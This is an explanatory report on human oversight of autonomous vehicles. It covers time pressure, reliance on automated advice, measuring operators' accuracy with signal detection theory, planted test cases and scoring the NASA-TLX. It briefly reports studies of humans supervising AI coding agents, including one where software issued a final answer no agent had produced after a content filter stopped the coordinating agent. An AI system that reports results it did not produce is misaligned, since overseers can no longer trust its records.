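Time limits can also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, uncovering each image piece by piece with a mouse. Those with 5 seconds detected threats less well than those with 10 and uncovered less of the image before deciding a bag was safe. Hurried operators may likewise approve a plan before looking at every camera.

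*Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (Xue, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) found a similar problem in a task closer to remote operation. Thirty aviation students each acted as a pilot who also supervises two drones. They had to correct abnormal readings, bring back drones that strayed out of their area and identify enemy aircraft on a radar display. Half the trials had a time limit of 2 seconds for easy tasks, 3 for medium ones and 4 for difficult ones.

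The students responded faster under time limits but made more errors. Failures to detect an abnormality accounted for more than half of all errors with a limit, but none without one. NASA-TLX workload scores also rose under the limits, with the strongest effect on the rating of time pressure. Xue and colleagues suggest that the students missed some abnormalities because they concentrated on the first one they found.

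The error rate rose most, by 35%, on the easy tasks, in which an alarm light and an arrow showed the student what to do. Xue and colleagues suspect that detailed prompts may do harm when time is short. But the easy tasks also had the shortest time limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the deadline. The limits were also far tighter than most remote assistance would need. The researchers based them on average reaction times because they wanted people to feel rushed, so a control room that sets its limit at the average would rush its operators too.

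### Deadlines and automated advice

Many remote operators receive a suggestion from the software along with the problem, and accepting it saves time. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. They used it more accurately when the system explained more of its reasoning, but this didn't cancel the harm from the shorter deadline.

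Whether deadlines make people accept bad advice depends partly on when they see the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants adopted. To create time pressure, they displayed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, although participants could exceed it.

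In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the timers. With the timers on, people who saw the advice first took 39 seconds per puzzle on average, and those who answered first took 56. The timers didn't significantly increase overreliance on advice shown first, but the design may have hidden an effect, because people who had worked under the timers kept much the same pace after they disappeared.

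The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work either with timers or without them throughout. This time, the timers increased overreliance on advice shown first. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, but they copied more of the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy was similar in both groups, but this is misleading for a control room because an average can hide missed errors, as it did for the delivery operator who approved every plan without looking. Asking operators for their own judgement first could reduce missed errors, but the time allowed has to include the extra seconds this takes.

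Relying more on automation isn't always harmful. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. Rieger and Manzey used a simulated medical search task in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Hua and colleagues report that a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure in that kind of task, but that people with the aid also searched less of the image when hurried.

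Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to match faces that stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants made a decision, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then decided again. The system's answer helped most after the 2-second view. Yet final accuracy was only 78% to 80% in the three conditions, well below the system's own. Participants accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers.

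Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase the number of system errors that people accepted. But the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Testing operators in a control room whose software is usually right presents the same problem, so the test needs enough wrong suggestions to show whether operators still reject them under a deadline.

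### Gaining time with a safe stop

If operators can't respond in the time available, a company can sometimes give them more. The vehicle can drive more slowly or ask for help sooner. It can also stop somewhere safe and wait, as Motional's cars typically do. Once the vehicle has stopped, a slow response causes a delay that gradually becomes more disruptive, rather than a collision.

Ships may need a different way to wait for an operator, since they can drift or block a channel. Christensen and colleagues describe a draft code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. When a ship leaves the conditions it can handle, the draft requires it to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The researchers built a system for the interval before the operator takes over. An AI model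 that interprets images chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a pre-approved set or holds the vessel in place. They tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run on the water. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones, but even that delay reduces the time available to respond.

If all 60 vehicles that request help from the delivery control room in an hour stop immediately, and response times follow the first lognormal example, the vehicles stand still for a total of about 23 minutes. If each vehicle can instead safely keep going for 30 seconds and stops only if it has no answer by then, about 12 vehicles stop and the total falls to just over 2 minutes. Delaying the stop is better for traffic, but only if the software can reliably judge that the vehicle has 30 safe seconds left. Stopping immediately relies less on the judgment of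 software that has already failed to interpret the scene.

A company also has to decide what happens when an operator doesn't answer a request in time. In the luggage experiment, running out of time counted as declaring the bag free of threats. A control room should have the vehicle hold its position rather than treat the lack of a response as approval.

Holding position can itself be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or just beyond a bend. In the Trondheim simulation, the ferry detected an approaching boat and stopped to let it pass, as its designers intended. That stop left the ferry in the path of a second boat, and the operator had 20 or 60 seconds to move the ferry.

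## Measuring diagnostic accuracy and completion time

Shift records show how long operators took to answer, but rarely whether they were right. Measuring diagnostic accuracy in a control room requires giving operators cases with known answers.

### Building the test

Creating a fault is the surest way to know its cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated robot arm drop objects by weakening its grip or by making the object heavier or more slippery. They trained software to identify the cause from different sensors. The software was right 99% of the time with the robot's force readings, but the best version using camera images was right only 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. They didn't test human observers, but an operator who sees only video of such a failure may also be guessing. A low score would then reflect the display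 more than the person, so a test designer should check that each case can be diagnosed from what is on the screen.

High scores can mislead too. When the robot failed to put an object into a container, software identified the cause from images 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% of the time from unfamiliar camera angles. One possible cause was that the container had been moved, and the software had learned where it usually appeared in the picture. Operators could take similar shortcuts. If every police cordon in a test comes from the same street at dusk, they may learn to recognise the street instead of the cordon. The harmless cases should therefore look like the hazardous ones, for example by showing lorries unloading on that street at dusk.

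Real incidents can supply test cases if independent evidence shows what happened. The NTSB reports that the school bus in the Austin incident had its own external cameras, which provide a record that doesn't depend on what the remote agent could see. Waymo could show its car's footage to other agents, stopping at the moment the car sent its question. It would also need clips of a school bus with its lights off and a city bus at a stop. Otherwise, agents could pass the test by answering "yes" every time.

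During a test, operators also need the information they would have at work. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave people written requests for help from a robot in an online game. People succeeded 76.2% of the time with reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, and 47.9% of the time without it. The researchers judged success by the final state of the game rather than by participants' reports. Researchers testing control-room operators can similarly check where a simulated vehicle ended up.

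The NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, which covers tests of nuclear plant operators and their equipment together, groups such concerns into four forms of validity: how well the test represents the system, how well it represents performance, whether the test design is sound, and whether the statistical conclusions are sound.

### Scoring detection, cause and response

It is better to score detection, diagnosis and response separately, because a single mark for the outcome can hide a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a test vehicle proposes to pass a lorry that is part of a police cordon. The operator flags the plan as unsafe and holds the vehicle, but thinks the lorry has broken down. The detection and response are right, but the diagnosis is wrong, and next time the same mistake might lead the operator to send the vehicle round the cordon.

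Operators can identify the cause of a fault by choosing from a list or answering in their own words. A list is easier to score but gives hints. Either way, researchers need to compare the score with what someone would get by always naming the most common cause. If 60% of the faults in a test are blocked sensors, a score of 60% is not evidence of diagnostic skill.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, divided oversight into finer steps. They asked 36 people to supervise an AI agent that wrote short pieces of Python code. Each person completed six tasks: two with correct code, two with a defect that automatic checks exposed, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

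The researchers had usable results for 71 of the silent-defect tasks:

| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, making 28 in total. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence like this but didn't realise what it meant. More checking would not have helped them, though it might have helped those who never tried a refund.

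A team can also detect a problem without correcting it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Those teams would have earned some credit for detection but none for response.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose 200 requests reach an operator in a test, and 20 of the proposed plans are hazardous. The operator's answers fall into four groups:

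| | Operator flags it | Operator calls it safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazardous plans | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| 180 safe plans | 18 false alarms | 162 correct approvals |

The hit rate, H, is the share of hazardous plans that the operator flags, here 18/20 or 90%. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of safe plans that the operator flags, here 18/180 or 10%. Overall accuracy is (18 + 162)/200, or 90%. An operator who always answers "safe", like the one who approved every delivery plan without looking, is also 90% accurate but flags none of the hazardous plans.

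Signal detection theory separately measures how well operators distinguish hazardous plans from safe ones and how willing they are to flag a plan. It assumes that each plan gives the operator some impression of danger, that hazardous plans tend to give a stronger one, and that the operator flags any plan whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that overall accuracy mixes the ability to distinguish plans with the willingness to flag them, as does the hit rate alone.

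Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from hazardous and safe plans, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, c, shows where the operator has set the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell the plans apart. The operator tends to answer "safe" when c is positive and to flag when c is negative. In the example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0.

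It helps to add a third operator, who flags a plan only when very sure:

| | Balanced operator | Always says "safe" | Flags only when sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Hazards caught, out of 20 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 180 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | No flags | 86% |
| d′ | 2.56 | Undefined | 2.54 |
| c | 0 | Undefined | 1.02 |

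The operator who flags only when sure has the best accuracy but lets eight hazardous plans through. This operator's d′ is close to the balanced operator's, so the two distinguish the plans about equally well. Training in how to spot a cordon would therefore probably do little, whereas an instruction to flag doubtful plans could help. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved rather than because they can no longer see the faults.

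The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common hazards are. If only 1% of plans were hazardous, about 8% of the balanced operator's flags would be right instead of 50%, even with the same hit and false alarm rates. This drop matters to whoever has to follow up the flags, but it doesn't mean the operator is less skilled.

The d′ formula assumes that operators' impressions of safe and unsafe plans follow normal curves with the same spread. Analysts can test this assumption with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. If operators rate each plan from 1 (certainly safe) to 6 (certainly unsafe), the analyst can calculate hit and false alarm rates at five thresholds and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and doesn't depend on the operator's threshold.

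Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. A common correction replaces 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate that rate. For the operator who always says "safe", this correction gives a d′ of about 0.8, even though the operator has not distinguished hazardous cases from safe ones. This happens because there are far fewer hazardous cases than safe ones. Reports of d′ should therefore include the four raw counts.

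### Planting rare cases

A control room needs planted cases to get a first estimate of diagnostic accuracy in a reasonable time. If one plan in 200 is hazardous and an operator handles 15 requests an hour, 100 hazardous plans take more than 1,300 hours to arrive, and somebody would still have to find out which plans had been hazardous.

People search differently when targets are common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of baggage and medical images. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to distinguish target from non-target (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction was consistent.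 A test in which half the plans are hazardous would therefore probably make operators look more alert to hazards than they are on an ordinary shift.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases improve detection. Volunteers searched simplified images, 4% of which contained targets. The study compared two people searching independently with one person searching a set in which planted targets raised the overall rate to 44%. In the version with imitation tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, without convincing evidence of a higher d′. In a version with letters, it raised the average time to answer "absent" from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Heavy planting can therefore distort measurements of completion time as well as accuracy.

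*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used planted displays more sparingly and had a better result. Its 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding planted displays, either scattered or in a block, helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed rare. But when students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Planting only police cordons may therefore do little to help operators notice cyclists.

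Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which airports use during real screening to insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. It tells screeners at once when they have found one. A remote operations centre could do something similar with recorded requests, provided that operators' answers to them cannot reach a real vehicle. One planted hazard per 120-request shift would raise the hazard rate from 0.5% to about 1.3% and give each operator roughly 220 test cases in a year of 220 shifts. Dropping planted cases whenever the queue is long would protect real vehicles but leave the busiest periods untested.

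The timing of planted cases should be unpredictable. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so the drop is only suggestive. Participants also caught more silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing their earlier results. One explained, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions." Operators may be similarly suspicious for a while after a planted case.

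In the studies Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards "absent" was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Operators still need to hear about their misses, so one option is to explain planted hazards immediately and report on ordinary requests in a periodic summary, although the evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

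Short tests also leave out the tedium of a shift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which a supervised 20-minute exam is unlikely to reproduce.

### How many cases are enough

An operator who catches 18 of 20 hazards has a hit rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. More cases narrow it slowly:

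| Hazards caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

The d′ of 2.56 is also imprecise, with an interval from about 1.8 to 3.4. A test with 20 hazards may identify an operator who misses half of them, but it can't rank two competent operators. About 100 hazards give a usable estimate for many purposes. Showing with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 5% of hazards requires the operator to catch 59 out of 59. Showing that the operator misses fewer than 1% requires 299 out of 299.

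These figures are based on the assumption that the cases are independent examples of the hazards that matter. If ten operators each judge the same 20 plans, they produce 200 answers about only 20 plans. In the coding study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A test with only one of those tasks would have given a very different impression of the same people. Adding different hazards is usually better than repeating a few.

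### Confidence and correctness

Asking operators how sure they are is much easier than planting cases, but in the coding study confidence was a poor measure of accuracy. Participants left 43 silent defects unresolved, and for 34 of them (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Wang and colleagues cite this result in discussing the limits of human oversight.

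Participants' average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first half of the session, it was 4.30 when they had and 4.12 when they had not; in the second half, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their results between the two halves did not clearly improve how well their confidence matched their success. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

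Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a 4 from one person did not mean more checking than a 3 from another. A supervisor could reasonably look at changes in one operator's ratings but shouldn't use the ratings to compare operators.

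The participants were checking short programs, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy may not be the same size among remote vehicle operators. But the conditions were similar, because the code looked plausible and had passed a check, just as a vehicle's plan may look sensible and have passed the software's own tests. A control room can look for the same gap by asking operators to rate their confidence in each test answer, then comparing the ratings with the results. If answers that operators call "90% certain" are right 70% of the time, their certainty is not a reliable basis for deciding which answers need a second look.

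### Allowing "cannot tell"

Some scenes don't show enough to answer the question. If passing cars hid the lights of the Austin school bus, the agent could only have guessed whether its signals were active. A test should include some cases in which "cannot tell" is the correct answer, and operators should have the same option at work.

The hit rate depends on how "cannot tell" answers are scored. Suppose an operator catches 12 of 20 hazards, misses two and answers "cannot tell" on six. Leaving out the six gives a hit rate of 86%, counting them as misses gives 60%, and counting them as catches gives 90%. If "cannot tell" makes the vehicle hold its position, the operator stopped 90% of the hazardous plans but identified only 60% of the hazards. Both figures belong in the results, along with how often the operator says "cannot tell" about safe plans, because an operator who always gave that answer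 would stop every hazardous plan but complete no deliveries.

Pathak and Krishna calculated when a robot should ask a person for help instead of acting on its own diagnosis, and the reasoning also suits an operator who can call a supervisor. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and asking costs 3. The person who answers is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then:

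expected cost of acting = 11 − 10p

expected cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less likely than that to be right. If a wrong repair adds 100 units instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Because confidence is unreliable, p should be estimated from measured accuracy on that type of problem.

The layout of the answers can also affect how often people choose "cannot tell". Pathak and Krishna offered AI models a similar option, "cannot be determined". In three of the six combinations of model and failure type they examined, the models chose it in 78% to 100% of cases when it was last in the list, but in 6% or less when it was first. Layout may affect human operators less, but the test should at least use the same layout as the live screen.

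### When to start and stop the clock

Completion time for a request should start when the vehicle sends it, as the time budget does. For a hazard without an alert, it should start when the hazard first becomes visible on the operator's screen. In both cases, it should end when the operator submits a final response. Recording when the operator opens the request, flags a problem and names a cause will show how long each step took. If the operator corrects an answer, the analyst needs the times of both answers, because the vehicle may have acted on the first.

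A fast response can be a sign that the participant missed a defect. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Studies therefore need to report times separately for right and wrong answers, along with the trade-off between speed and accuracy that any time limit creates.

Trials that end early cause a related problem. Suppose a company tests two displays on ten difficult requests each, with a limit of 60 seconds:

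| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly resolved | 8, after 40 s on average | 5, after 25 s on average |
| Not resolved | 2, stopped at 60 s | 5, abandoned after 10 s |
| Average time, all trials | 44 s | 17.5 s |
| Average time, resolved trials only | 40 s | 25 s |
| Correctly resolved within 60 s | 80% | 50% |

Display B looks faster on both averages because operators gave up on half of the requests. Leaving out the abandoned requests doesn't fix this, since the five that remain may have been the easiest. The fairest comparison is the share of all requests that operators have correctly resolved by 10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds, counting abandoned requests and wrong answers as unresolved at each time.

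A trial that reaches the 60-second limit shows only that the operator needed more than 60 seconds, so recording it as a 60-second completion makes the average too low. Statistical methods can account for such cut-off times, but they shouldn't treat an operator who gives up as someone who would have finished at the usual rate.

Technical failures need their own label. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A control room could make the same mistake if an operator's connection drops and the system records the vehicle's default response as the operator's decision. The log should include who or what produced each answer, and testers should report how many trials they lost to technical failures.

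## Giving and scoring the NASA-TLX

The NASA-TLX is a common questionnaire for measuring how hard an operator had to work, which completion times and accuracy tests don't show. The operator rates six aspects of a task, and the ratings are combined into a workload score from 0 to 100. This takes only a few minutes, but researchers give and score the questionnaire in several ways, and the same six ratings can produce very different scores.

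### From 19 factors to six

In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) describe the research behind the index, led by Sandra Hart at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so two people can have different workloads on the same task. Earlier studies had often asked people for a single overall rating of workload. These ratings varied widely, partly because some people rated how difficult the task was and others rated how hard they had tried.

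To find out what people meant by workload, the researchers asked workers in a wide range of occupations about 19 possible factors. More than 60% of the workers considered at least 14 of the factors equivalent to workload. Volunteers then rated these 14 after laboratory tasks and simulated flights, and the researchers turned the most relevant ones into ten rating scales. One scale was for overall workload, and the other nine were for task difficulty, time pressure, the person's own performance, mental effort, physical effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity.

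Hart and Staveland pooled 16 experiments that had used these scales, with 247 people and 3,461 sets of ratings. The tasks ranged from mental arithmetic to flying a simulator. The task closest to control-room work was a simulation in which one person supervised several semi-automatic systems and decided which needed attention first. Hart and Staveland wanted scales that responded when a task became harder, matched people's overall ratings and added information that the other scales did not.

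The NASA-TLX's developers cut the nine component scales to six. They split task difficulty into mental demand and physical demand, and renamed time pressure temporal demand. They merged the two effort scales, a decision they called arbitrary, and kept performance and frustration. They dropped stress because it overlapped with almost every other scale, and type of activity because it had little connection with workload. They also dropped fatigue because people seemed to regard it as separate from workload, although few of the experiments had deliberately varied it. A company worried about fatigue on night shifts therefore needs to measure it separately.

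The weights were meant to account for people's different ideas of workload. In the nine-scale version, before the experiment, each person chose the scale that mattered more to workload in general from each of 36 pairs. The weighted averages varied about 20% less between people than single overall ratings did, but they were not much better at detecting changes in the task. Hart and Staveland concluded that the weights should depend on the task as well as the person, since the main source of workload, such as time pressure or physical strain, may differ between tasks. In the final version, people make the choices with a specific task in mind.

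Six men then tried the new index on 13 tasks. Scores with task-specific weights detected differences between versions of a task better than a single overall rating did. Researchers still dispute whether the score is a valid measure of workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) review the theoretical and methodological issues in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*

### What the ratings cover

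| Rating | What the person considers | What could raise it for a remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering and searching | Working out from several camera feeds why a lorry has stopped |
| Physical demand | Pushing, turning and other bodily activity | Steering a car from a remote driving station |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the work | A countdown on the screen or a queue of waiting vehicles |
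| Performance | How successful they were and how satisfied they feel | Doubt about whether an approved plan was safe |
| Effort | How hard they worked to perform as they did | Checking every camera before each answer |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed | Video that keeps freezing |

Five of the scales run from low to high, and Performance runs from good to poor, so a high number on any scale raises the workload score.

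The three demand scales describe the task, while the effort scale describes how the person responds to it. An operator with a long queue might cope by looking only at the front camera, so effort could be low even though temporal demand is still high. Hart and Staveland note that people under heavy demands may drop tasks or lower their standards instead of trying harder.

The performance rating is the operator's own opinion and, like confidence, can be wrong. Someone who unknowingly approved an unsafe plan would probably rate their performance as good, which would lower their workload score.

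### Giving the questionnaire

Before a session, the person running it has to decide which stretch of work the ratings will cover. NASA's manual for the computer version allows ratings during a task, after each part of it or at the end. In a simulator, a good time to collect ratings is straight after a block of requests. In a live control room, operators should finish any open request before giving ratings, and a paper form or spoken ratings may be more practical than a computer program.

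Operators can also rate their work while watching a recording of it, pausing after each part. NASA's manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which ratings from replays correlated highly with those given at the time. This could suit remote operation well, since companies can record what operators see. The replay should include the alerts and the queue as well as the camera feeds, or operators may forget how rushed they were.

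Next, the operators read the definitions and instructions. According to the instructions, workload is a personal experience that no external standard can measure, and people should consider each scale separately. The instructions also include a reminder that performance runs from good on the left to bad on the right, because this order has confused some people. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* page reprints the full questions. Operators should practise on a few tasks before the ratings count, and keep the definitions in front of them throughout.

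After the task, each operator marks one point on each of six lines. Each line has 20 equal intervals, with 21 tick marks counting both ends. The ends have labels such as "low" and "high", but no numbers are shown. The leftmost tick mark scores 0, and each one to the right adds 5, up to 100. Hart and Staveland cite advice that 10 to 20 steps work best, because people can't reliably make finer distinctions and tend to choose round numbers when offered more.

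Operators giving only a raw score can stop there. For a weighted score, operators also compare the six scales in pairs. They see all 15 possible pairs in random order and pick the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times an operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight, and the six weights always add up to 15.

Operators don't have to repeat the choices after every trial, because one set of weights can serve several versions of a task if the sources of workload are similar. NASA's researchers used a single set for a target-finding task even though they varied its time pressure and difficulty, because separate sets made the score only slightly more sensitive. In the delivery control room, one set could cover all requests to approve a plan. If the operators also drove vehicles remotely, they would need another set for driving.

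The guidance conflicts on whether people should make the choices before or after the ratings. The manual says the exact time is not critical, but people must have had some experience of the task first. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes people choosing at the beginning of a study. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) also prefer this order in *Weight watchers*, because people who have just rated a task may confuse how high a rating was with how much that scale matters. Experienced operators can reasonably choose first, but people who are new to the job should choose after a practice session.

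According to Hart and Staveland, the six ratings take less than a minute and the 15 paired choices take no more than two minutes. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, timed the questionnaire online and found a median of 81 seconds for the ratings alone and 156 seconds for the full version. When they asked people to rate the questionnaire itself with the NASA-TLX, the median frustration rating was 70 out of 100 for the full version and 40 for the short one. Only seven people completed the full version and ten the short one, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that operators may resent the paired choices more than the time they take.

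The way operators enter their ratings also affects the score. When Hart and Staveland compared three methods, ratings on a computer were 2 points higher on average than spoken ones and 7 points higher than those on paper. The tasks ranked in much the same order with all three methods, so any of them can work if everyone uses the same one. If control room operators used paper to rate their workload with an old display and a computer to rate it with a new one, the 7-point difference could look like a rise in workload.

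### Calculating the score

Suppose a delivery operator has just finished a simulated hour with many difficult requests:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 1,025 |

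The Weighted TLX score is the total of the last column divided by 15:

1,025 / 15 = 68.3

The Raw TLX score ignores the weights and is the plain average of the six ratings:

320 / 6 = 53.3

The two scores differ by 15 points, mainly because of physical demand. The operator rated it at 10, which lowers the raw average, but never chose it in the pairwise comparisons, so it has no effect on the weighted score. Averaging the other five ratings equally would give 62. The rest of the difference comes from the operator giving the largest weights to mental and temporal demand, which also had the highest ratings.

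Weighting can also lower the score, because a large weight on a low rating pulls it down. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, people named physical demand as the main source of workload in a task that required keeping an unstable display under control, yet rated it at only 26. With the delivery operator's six ratings, different choices in the paired comparisons could produce scores from about 38 to 69.

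### Whether to keep the weights

Many researchers drop the weights to save time. Hart surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed the index, and 29 of them compared raw and weighted scores. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick", because some of the 29 found the raw score more sensitive to changes in the task, some found it less sensitive, and others found no difference.

The original research only modestly supports the weights. With the nine earlier scales, Hart and Staveland found that weighted scores varied less between people than plain averages did, and responded better to changes in the task. But those weights came from 36 choices about workload in general, while the final index uses 15 choices about the specific task. For the six-scale version, they report that the weighted score did better than a single overall rating, not that it did better than a plain average.

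Virtanen and colleagues accept that the scales can differ in importance but argue that the paired choices measure the differences badly. An operator has to pick one scale from each pair, even if both mattered equally. An operator who chooses consistently also always gets weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, because the most important scale wins all five of its comparisons, the next wins four, and so on. The weights are therefore the same whether the first scale mattered slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

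Two subscales can have equal weights only if some of the person's choices contradict each other. In Hart and Staveland's worked example, mental demand, effort and frustration are each chosen three times. Given the other weights, the person must have ranked these three in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. This may be a sensible way to express a tie, but it could equally be a careless mistake, and the score is the same either way.

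The method also caps each scale's weight at 5 out of 15, or 33%. If an operator's choices are consistent, one scale always gets a weight of zero and drops out of the score, even if the operator thinks it matters only slightly less than the other five.

Virtanen and colleagues tried two alternatives with F/A-18 fighter pilots in a simulator. In the Swing method, people give 100 points to the most important scale, the same to any that matter equally, and fewer to the rest. Each scale's weight is its points divided by the total. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare all 15 pairs but also rate how much more important one scale is than the other, from 1 for equal to 9. The calculation includes a check for contradictory answers.

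Suppose the delivery operator used Swing and gave 100 points to mental demand, 90 to temporal demand, 80 to effort, 60 to performance, 50 to frustration and 20 to physical demand. The weights would be 25%, 22.5%, 20%, 15%, 12.5% and 5%, and the score would be 62.6. This is between the raw and weighted scores because the order of importance is the same as before but the weights differ less.

Twenty pilots chose weights with all three methods, and 16 of them gave 715 sets of ratings after simulated air combat missions. The choice of method changed the average score by up to 7 points:

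| Method | Average workload score |
|---|---|
| Original paired choices | 50.3 |
| AHP | 49.9 |
| Swing | 47.0 |
| Raw TLX | 43.0 |

The differences were statistically significant, but nobody knows the pilots' true workload, so the averages can't show which method is most accurate. The two alternatives also gave different results for the 17 pilots who reached the 33% limit with the original method. With AHP, 16 of them gave their top scale more than 33%, up to 48%, but with Swing all 17 gave it less than 30%, so it is unclear whether the limit made the original weights too small. Swing is still the easier replacement because it allows ties and needs only six numbers.

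Weights matter less when the aim is to rank tasks by difficulty. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings that apparently came from the same group of pilots. A plain average of five scales, without physical demand, put the missions in almost the same order as the full weighted score, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Some agreement was inevitable because the two scores shared five ratings, but the result suggests that the weights had little effect on which missions seemed hardest.

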